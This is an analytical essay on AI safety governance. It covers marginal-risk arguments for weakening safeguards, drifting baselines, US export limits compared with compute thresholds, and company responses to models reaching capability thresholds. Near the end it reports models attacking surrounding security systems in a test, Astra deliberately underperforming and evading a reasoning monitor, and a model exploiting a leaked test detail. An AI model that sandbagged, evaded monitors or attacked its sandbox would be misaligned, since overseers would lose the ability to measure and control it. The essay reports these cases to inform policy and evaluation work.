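Meta's definition has a different problem, because it counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release models that could each guide a terrorist through making a weapon, the terrorist could use one in place of the other, so neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the owners liable.

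### Does total risk really stay the same?

The argument for lowering safeguards has four premises:

- A competitor's model has reached the same dangerous level.
- The competitor's safeguards are weaker.
- Reducing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.
- A costly safeguard that does not reduce total risk is not worth keeping.

A company will often struggle to establish even the first of these. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model definitely required them. A company that is unsure about its own model will know even less about a competitor's, especially if it relies on published scores that come from different tests or are exaggerated. If it overestimates how dangerous the competitor's model is, it may drop its safeguards when no other model on the market is as dangerous as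 its own.

Safeguards are also hard to judge from outside. The competitor may keep some of them secret, and two companies can achieve similar protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards. Joint testing could help, and companies have sometimes done it. But competition gives each company a motive to believe that its competitors are less careful.

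The third premise is the most important, because better information alone would not make it true. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say the premise would hold only if criminals knew about the riskier model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together.

Suppose 100 criminals want help with an attack. Company A's safeguards stop 90% of them, and company B's stop 50%. If everyone knows about B and can easily use it, all 100 go there and 50 get help, so A's stronger safeguards achieve nothing. But suppose 70 of them stay with A, because it is better known or because they can't run B's model on their own computers. Then 7 get help from A and 15 from B, 22 in total. If A lowers its safeguards to B's level, the total rises to 50. Even if A stops 60%, remaining slightly more protective than B as OpenAI's policy requires, the total is 43, nearly twice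 the original 22.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. One model may be better at planning an attack and another at writing the software for it, so an attacker with access to both could do more than with either alone. The effect will vary with the attacker, since a government's hackers probably know every available model, while a lone amateur may try only the most famous one.

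The argument works much worse for accidents, such as a model giving harmful medical advice or encouraging a suicidal user, because more users means more accidents. Say a well-protected model seriously harms one user in 10 million, and a poorly protected one harms one in a million. A company with 300 million users and good protection then harms 30 people, while a competitor with 50 million users and poor protection harms 50. If the company lowers its protection to the competitor's level, it will harm 300 people, and the competitor will still harm 50.

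Each new model can also raise the chance that humans lose control of at least one. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double. The increase would be smaller if both models shared a flaw and tended to fail together. It could be larger if escaped models exchanged code or reinforced each other's harmful behaviour, as Williams and colleagues fear.

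A marginal test can become more lenient as the world becomes more dangerous. If existing systems pose no risk of a catastrophe, a new system with an independent 10% chance of causing one adds ten percentage points to the total risk. If existing systems already have an 80% chance of causing it, the same new system adds only two points, because the catastrophe would probably happen anyway. A company that accepts up to three points of added risk would reject the system in the first case and release it in the second.

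### A sudden race or a slow rise

Measuring a new model's risk against competitors' models can weaken safety through a race to the bottom, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow so as not to fall behind. The least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would keep it from becoming the least careful, but would still let it weaken its safeguards if an even less careful newcomer appeared.

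In what Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" dynamic, risk builds up through small changes without anyone having to abandon anything. If six companies each make two changes a year, and each change adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, the total rises by 1.2 points a year, even though each company can honestly call its own changes small. This could happen without competitive pressure, and even with only one company.

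A race begins with an event that others can notice, such as a company announcing that it has removed a filter, so a regulator may have a chance to intervene before other companies follow. A slow rise in risk has no such event, so someone has to keep an estimate of the total risk to notice it. No single company has the information to do that well.

### The railway rule

Companies in other industries can seldom excuse their risks by pointing to a worse competitor. As Williams and colleagues write, an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because another company had killed more people. The closest parallel they find is in biological research, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add little risk, but governments still regulate that research strictly.

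European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, short for the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If a railway's signalling system fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, its replacement must do at least as well. If the replacement fails dangerously only once in 20 million hours and becomes the state of the art, the next system must match that.

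GAMAB therefore uses a rolling baseline that should only become safer, whereas the baseline in the AI companies' clauses can become more dangerous when a careless developer enters the market. GAMAB's baseline could still drift if small losses of safety went undetected, as with the hip implants that resembled earlier ones. GAMAB also suits replacements better than additions. A new signalling system usually replaces the old one, but a new AI model joins those already in use, so total risk can grow even if no model is more dangerous than the last.

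Applied to AI, the principle would let a developer release a more capable model only if better safeguards made up for the added danger. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a similar possibility, that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. This would work like GAMAB if the baseline were the most careful developer's practice, but it would allow the race to the bottom if the baseline were the least careful developer's.

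### When a safeguard achieves nothing

These points don't refute the last premise of the companies' argument. A safeguard that doesn't reduce risk has drawbacks and no benefit. For example, a filter may refuse legitimate researchers, and the engineers who maintain it could be working on a safeguard that does reduce risk.

The premise is strongest when the alternative is freely available, as it is where the EU code exempts weaker models from protection against theft. A thief can easily find and obtain the free model and would usually gain little from having both. Google DeepMind's security clause applies the same reasoning. According to Williams and colleagues, it is less clear whether the EU would accept this reasoning for safeguards against misuse, where these conditions are much less likely to hold.

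Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, so the world might become less safe. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind.

The concern is reasonable but much harder to test than a claim about one filter. It depends on what the careful company would achieve by continuing to compete, and the company has an obvious interest in estimating that highly. Anthropic also says the situation it fears has not yet arisen. And caution can help a company commercially, since a reputation for safety may attract customers and staff.

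Anthropic's policy also uses comparisons with competitors to raise its own standards. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model capable of automating AI research, it promises to delay its own such model, if necessary, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection before it proceeds. But it warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

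## Numerical thresholds that technology overtakes

A law can avoid arguments about baselines by setting a numerical threshold, so that everyone can tell whether it covers a product. But as the technology improves, a fixed threshold may within a few years cover ordinary products or miss dangerous ones. Officials then have to raise it, keep it or replace it with another measure. The United States faced this choice repeatedly when it limited exports of fast computers, and legislators now face it with the compute thresholds in AI laws.

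### The limit on exporting fast computers

The US government required a licence to export fast computers because foreign armed forces can use them to design weapons, break codes and manage battles. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that the Commerce Department set the threshold at 195 MTOPS in 1992, when only a few supercomputers existed and American companies made almost all of them.

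From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could export freely to close allies in tier 1 and sell almost nothing to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. Most of the disputes concerned tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table shows the speed above which a civilian buyer in tier 3 needed a licence. The limits for 1992 and 1994 predate the tiers, and military buyers had a lower limit from 1996 until August 2000.

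| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in about ten years, though no single increase after 1996 did much more than triple it. In February 2006 President Bush replaced MTOPS with a new measure and set the limit at 0.75 "weighted teraflops".

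### Why the limit kept rising

Each time they raised the limit, the Clinton and Bush administrations gave much the same reason, that computers above the old limit had become so widely available that the United States could no longer control who got them.

In October 1999 a computer with eight of Intel's Pentium processors could reach almost 9,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), well above the 7,000 limit that President Clinton had just raised. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed an export licence under the 1996 rule.

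Buyers could also link ordinary machines into a cluster. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit was 28,000. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, also had a cluster. Government and industry experts told the GAO that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure, partly because it ignored clustering.

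Manufacturers also pressed for higher limits. The 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry coalition. Officials accepted the industry's forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, capable of nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would sell in large numbers within months. They also accepted that foreign competitors would capture the Chinese market if the limit stayed at 85,000 MTOPS.

### What the auditors objected to

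Under a 1997 law, the president had to justify each increase to Congress by reporting on:

- how far other countries could supply computers between the old limit and the new one
- all the potential military uses of those computers
- how those uses would affect national security

The auditors repeatedly found that presidents concentrated on availability and neglected national security. The evidence on availability was also sometimes weak. The 1996 increase, which predated the law, relied on a Stanford University study that had not shown the computers to be uncontrollable, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998).

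In a 1999 report, President Clinton conceded that computers in the range newly freed from controls had significant military uses, such as designing aircraft and developing sensors to detect submarines. He said they would need controls if they were less widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) objected that the president had not defined "widely available" and had implied more foreign competition than existed. American companies and their partners still dominated the market for all but the slower machines.

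The auditors checked the 2002 forecast by contacting the ten companies that President Bush's report had named as makers of the new servers. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one, Unisys, was producing them by May 2002. Defense Department officials told the auditors that the new limit was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the department's military computing needs.

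The dispute continued after the measure changed. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) examined 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed since 2002 under extensive conditions. Under the new limit, companies could export 28 of them to countries such as China without a licence or conditions. The Defense Department replied that analysing every military use was impractical and that computers lasted only three to six years. The auditors answered that a machine too old for the US government could still help another country's armed forces.

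### Drift or correct adjustment?

An export limit is useful only if it keeps computers from people who would misuse them. If a weapons laboratory can build an equivalent machine from parts on open sale, a licence requirement costs an American company a sale without protecting anyone. Most of the increases before 2002 look reasonable by this standard. If the limit had stayed at 195, exporters would have needed a licence for almost every personal computer.

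The 2002 increase is harder to defend, because the computers it exempted from licensing were not yet widely available. The State Department argued that clustering had made control impossible anyway, but a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster did not match a single fast machine, and running a cluster was harder than building one. Waiting would have done little harm, because in 2001 companies applied for only 16 licences for computers at or above the old limit, and the government approved all but one.

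The United States also helped make fast computers widely available. American companies supplied most of the world's fast computers and could sell the processors abroad with few restrictions. Each time officials relaxed the controls, they therefore added to the supply they could cite as a reason to relax them again.

The spread of these computers did not make them less dangerous. A 2001 report from the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The limit that President Bush announced in January 2002 was 19 times that level. By then the limit reflected what the government thought it could control. That is a legitimate basis for an export limit, but someone still needed to keep track of the danger.

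By law, the president's report needed to cover only computers between the old limit and the new one, so its baseline moved with each increase. Congress separately ordered a yearly assessment of the cumulative effect of military-sensitive exports, but the Defense Department had not completed it by 2002. That assessment needed to cover only licensed exports, so each increase in the limit would have removed more computers from it.

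The exports may have done little harm. Scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, as McLoughlin and Fergusson note, and simulating a nuclear explosion takes data from real tests, which few countries have. But the government raised the limit seven times without properly finding out how much harm the exports did. The increases were mostly sound judgements about what could be controlled, but they let the baseline for danger drift because nobody assessed the total change.

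### Where the AI numbers came from

The 10^26 FLOP threshold entered American policy with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more compute than that. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the number as a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order, but California, New York and Illinois have since put 10^26 into their own laws.

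No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when Biden signed the order, Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The EU's threshold of 10^25 also dates from 2023, but it was just below the compute used to train the best models of the time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for either threshold.

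Developers seldom disclose how much computation they used, so the number of models above each line is uncertain. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, names 33 models above 10^25 operations and mentions 22 more that might be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI forecast, gives a range of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, so the total in late 2026 is probably well above 33.

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These projections count a model and its later retrained versions as one, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

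Outsiders who estimate a model's training computation can easily put it on the wrong side of a regulatory threshold. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating computation from benchmark scores, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10^24, so it would have wrongly placed the model above a threshold of 10^25. A regulator therefore needs the developer's own records.

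### Why the same number means less each year

Better algorithms make training computation a poorer proxy for danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that improvements in language-model algorithms have the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months. At that rate, capabilities that required 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would require about 5 × 10^24 by December 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold.

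Developers and users can also use computation during inference, when a trained model answers questions. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or try many times and keep the best result. If a model breaks into a test network on 5% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, without any further training. Repeated attempts are especially useful in hacking because the attacker can see at once whether a break-in worked.

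*Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training needs only 10^24 if the system compensates with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. The paper finds that none of the existing compute-threshold regimes imposes a duty on inference. The EU counts some computation beyond the first stage of training, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, but not the computation that customers use afterwards.

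A company can also start from a model that someone else trained, or distil a large model into a small one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. It quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

### Finding the leaders or marking the danger

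Whether officials should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the leading developers has to rise as they train larger models, while one meant to mark a dangerous level of ability has to fall as better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the computation behind the largest models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2012. Suppose 10^25 FLOP was the right line for both purposes at the end of 2023, that this growth continued, and that the computation needed for a given ability halved every nine months:

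| End of year | Line that tracks the leading models | Line that tracks a fixed level of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^23 |

After three years the two lines differ by a factor of almost 700, so no single number can serve both purposes. The rates are rough. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is probably too low, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 in early 2025. A higher figure would widen the gap.

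If regulators kept lowering a compute threshold as the compute needed for a given capability fell, the threshold would soon cover small companies and universities. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Many of them cannot do anything dangerous, because a model's capabilities also depend on what its developer trains it to do.

The EU's AI Act does not settle whether its compute threshold is mainly meant to mark dangerous models or to identify the leading ones. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold that marks danger, but more efficient hardware allows larger training runs, which is a reason to raise a threshold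 used to identify the leading models.

### Who may move the line

The Commission can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that is quicker than amending the Act itself. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April, the Commission had still not committed to an update.

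California's law requires only a yearly reassessment, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the number. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that an agency can update a definition faster and with more expertise, but a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. American presidents could change the computer export limit themselves, and they announced five increases between July 1999 and January 2002. Congress asked for reasons each time but did not make the increases depend on whether those reasons were adequate.

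### Matching the most advanced models

Some definitions avoid the need for updates by comparing models with one another. The commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026). The EU's definition of "high-impact capabilities" works the same way. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can try to avoid the extra duties by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

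A relative definition keeps the regulated group small however fast the technology moves, but it is a rolling baseline that rises whenever a developer releases a new leading model. Suppose a law covers every model that scores at least 90% of the leader's score on the earlier capability index, where serious danger begins at 200. Model 8 leads with 214, so the law covers it. If a rival then releases a model that scores 250, the cut-off rises to 225 and the law no longer covers model 8, even though its capabilities haven't changed. Another company could then release a new model that scores 214 without ever being subject to the law.

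The same definition would have covered model 0, at 100, when it was the best in the world and no danger to anyone. Oddly, the law also covers more models when the leaders slow down and others catch up, and it stops covering most of a company's competitors when that company leaps ahead.

Model 8 can still add significant danger after a stronger model goes on sale if the stronger model has good safeguards and model 8 does not. A defender who again used the marginal-risk argument about competitors would be wrong in that case. The EU's threshold limits the problem because a model above 10^25 FLOP stays covered until its developer proves that it has fallen behind. If the Commission raised the threshold a lot, it would remove much of this protection.

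### Raise it, keep it or replace it

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, thinks the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill is far too low. In an October post, he wrote that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he added that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models, and that the costs could give rich laboratories an edge over smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

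The forecasts suggest that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP will cover many more companies. But a threshold near 10^27 would miss models that their developers treat as potentially dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training it took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Legislators can also spare small firms without changing the threshold. California applies its strictest rules only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million, although this would exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model.

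Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities. The definition should cover a relatively small number of models that represent "today's technological frontier and tomorrow's greatest risks". The models at the frontier may not be the ones that pose the greatest risks. A cheap model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would be a great risk even if it were two years behind the frontier.

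Others, including the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, would keep compute thresholds as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* and Transformer's late-2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also take this position. On this view, compute determines which models to test, and the test results determine which to restrict. Transformer argues that testing every new model would ruin many startups, and that most of the models tested would be obviously harmless.

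Transformer also proposes a better reason for raising the threshold than the one American presidents gave for computers. Regulators would test the models above it and raise it only if they found nothing dangerous. By late 2026 the leading models no longer meet that condition, since OpenAI itself has classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. The article leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall in the long run.

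A numerical threshold works only if the dangerous models are above it, and that becomes less certain every year as training gets cheaper and developers make heavier use of inference. Testing capabilities directly would solve this problem, but a developer might then not learn that the law applied until after it had skipped precautions during training.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, once combined a compute threshold with a performance threshold. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as any model trained with enough computation to reasonably be expected to match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. Because the performance baseline was fixed at 2024, the law would have reached smaller and smaller training runs as algorithms improved, without anyone having to change the number.

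Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and legislators replaced the performance clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. This requirement has the opposite effect to the performance clause, because it narrows the bill's coverage as computation gets cheaper. If a 10^26 run cost $120 million in 2024 and the price of computation then halved, the same run would cost $60 million and the bill would no longer cover it. The performance clause also had a weakness. It measured general ability, so it could miss a model that was mediocre at most things but very good at hacking.

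## What happened as AI models approached company thresholds

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, so they don't go out of date just because training gets cheaper. But each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and can change them. Most of the thresholds were written when no model was close to reaching them. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both had models that reached a threshold or came so close that the company couldn't rule out that they had.

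### What prompts a full assessment

A thorough assessment can take specialists weeks, so companies need a rule for when to repeat it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the timing and frequency of tests among the features company frameworks share.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation, so doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the algorithms is a fourfold increase. From October 2024, Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had received a comprehensive assessment. It also lengthened the three-month interval to six months' worth of improvements from later training and better tools.

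Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The third release after a full assessment has 3.4 times as much as the assessed model, so it gets only quick tests. The fourth has 5.1 times as much and needs a full assessment. A series of small releases could avoid a full assessment only for a while, because the baseline stayed fixed between assessments. The time limit covered gains that came without a large rise in effective compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, similarly aimed to assess models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of later training.

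The companies now rely more on judgement. Anthropic does extra risk analysis if a new model is "significantly" more capable than those it has already analysed. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls for an assessment when the company first releases a frontier model, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. OpenAI applies its framework to any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risk. Those releases include every frontier model it plans to release, but an incremental update or a distilled model counts only if its capabilities have increased by an unexpectedly significant amount.

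OpenAI adds in a footnote that if a model fell short of the High level, models fine-tuned or distilled from it will ordinarily need no further safety measures. The framework does not specify whether to measure gains in capability from the model the company assessed or from the latest update, so a series of small updates to a model that fell just short could produce one well above the High level.

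### Which year counts as normal

Some thresholds are defined relative to a fixed year, so later releases do not change the baseline. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. One way for a model to reach the Critical level in AI self-improvement is to let the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.

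Google DeepMind used to have a baseline of this kind for AI research. Its threshold was progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later wording, "substantially accelerating from historical rates", has no number or dates. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". If progress speeds up by 30% a year after 2024, then by 2027 it will be 2.2 times as fast as in 2024, which is more than the 2x in the old wording. But an assessor in 2027 who takes the 2026 rate as "historical" will find an increase of only 30%.

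A fixed baseline becomes harder to use as time passes. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra below that level. People who have worked with AI every day for two years may not know how fast they would be without it, so the comparison is reliable only if the company kept good records from 2024.

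### Safeguards without proof at Anthropic

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and it released every model before May 2025 under ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it applied ASL-3 even though it had not established that the model had passed this threshold. The company said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

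Part of the evidence came from a trial in which small groups drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The result was worrying but not conclusive, because someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out. Anthropic added filters that block dangerous exchanges about such weapons as they happen. It also made the model's weights harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

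Anthropic applied new safeguards to Opus 4 because it required good evidence that the model was below the threshold, and the evidence was inconclusive. If it had instead required proof that the model was dangerous, Opus 4 would have stayed under the old safeguards. A slightly better successor, with slightly stronger but still inconclusive evidence, might have stayed under them too. Anthropic's approach can impose filters on a model that doesn't need them, which mostly inconveniences legitimate biologists.

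But eight days before the release, the company also revised its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with privileged access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic disclosed the change and may have had good reasons for it, since such people are exceptionally hard to stop. The revision left the threshold in place, but it made the security standard easier to meet just before the standard first applied.

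### Astra and the rule to halt development

OpenAI wrote rules for Critical models long before it had one. The first version of its framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below with safeguards in place, and to release it only if it scored "medium" or below. The April 2025 version requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. That version contains no such standard, but OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

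The company had not done so by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run. New monitoring raised the computing cost of the work it covered by roughly 20%.

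OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, and by September 3 it had rated Astra Critical and released it. Whether the company followed its own rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied from August 7, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra, but it continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. If it applied only from the formal rating on September 1, no halt was required, because the new requirements were already in place. The later date fits the rule's wording better, but it makes a halt easy to avoid, because the company decides when to issue the rating and can write the missing standards first.

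OpenAI wrote those standards within weeks, with a valuable product almost ready. Setting thresholds early should prevent this. On September 28, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes protections for research, internal use and public release. So when Astra came out, nobody outside the company could compare its safeguards with a Critical standard that predated the model.

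The safeguards became stricter, and some of the evidence for them is encouraging. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a simulated test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The delays also used up time and computing power, which OpenAI would have had no reason to give up if it didn't take its thresholds seriously.

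It is less clear who inside OpenAI now applies the thresholds. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Nothing above Critical

Astra crossed OpenAI's threshold with a large jump in capability over Sol. On a set of 22 software targets resembling OpenAI's own internal systems, Sol broke into one and Astra into ten. In a test of working out how programs function without seeing their source code, Sol solved 68.7% of the problems and Astra 99.2%, given four attempts at each. Almost any trigger would have caught gains this large, so the case does not show how well OpenAI's framework handles small steps.

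OpenAI based the Critical rating on automated tests and expert assessments. OpenAI reports that in the expert assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In the automated tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but OpenAI warns that the model may already have encountered some of those flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one that it remembered. It still did much better than Sol on flaws made public after its training data ended.

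OpenAI's published results on the newer flaws are for Astra with the special access that the company offers for defensive security work, so an ordinary customer using the default version would probably get less help.

Astra and a far stronger successor would both be rated Critical, because OpenAI's framework has no higher level. If the company decides that its existing safeguards report still covers the risk, a later model may not count as a covered release. OpenAI could then release each model with safeguards it had judged sufficient for a weaker one. To prevent this, the company would have to treat a large gain within the Critical level as a reason for a new assessment.

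### When the tests change

A company can also move a threshold by replacing the tests it uses to check whether models have reached it. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its hacking tests for the High level because models had come close to perfect scores. It also retired two of the three tests it had used for Critical ability in biology and added three new ones. Each change makes it harder to compare Astra with earlier models.

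These replacements look justified. In one of the retired biology tests, some versions of the model had inferred from the name of a file setting that each question had a single right answer, a fact OpenAI had meant to conceal. The company published Astra's results on both old tests before dropping them, and Astra scored below Sol on each, far from the level that would have suggested a Critical rating. Astra also fell short of the marks OpenAI set for the new tests. But the company admits that those marks were difficult to set. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus an empirical baseline for one test, so a reasonable person could have set the marks higher or lower.

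All these tests measure a model's abilities accurately only if the model tries. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI has not reported that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it did try to hide its abilities. As models approach a threshold, a score just below it may therefore become weaker evidence that they are safe.

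### Counting the changes

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, because anecdotes about single revisions can mislead, and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions covering 710 commitments. For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the newer version kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added it, or moved it to another document. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, who must act, at what threshold, how firmly or with what result.

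Zhu then checked whether the companies' own accounts of their revisions disclosed the changes. Eight of the pairs came with such an account, for example a list of changes or a blog post. There were 392 material changes in those eight pairs. The accounts clearly identified 140 of them, about 36%. For another 134, they mentioned the general kind of commitment but not how it had changed. They did not mention the remaining 118 at all. For instance, OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version made this optional, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentions it.

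Of 306 material changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of these 230 changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Carelessness alone would probably have produced more similar rates, though Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. The people who write accounts of the revisions may just be keenest to describe what is new.

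The figure of 64% for changes that companies did not clearly identify needs some care:

- It leaves out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up text showing every edit, and four xAI revisions with no account at all. Including the first group would lower the figure, and including the second would raise it.
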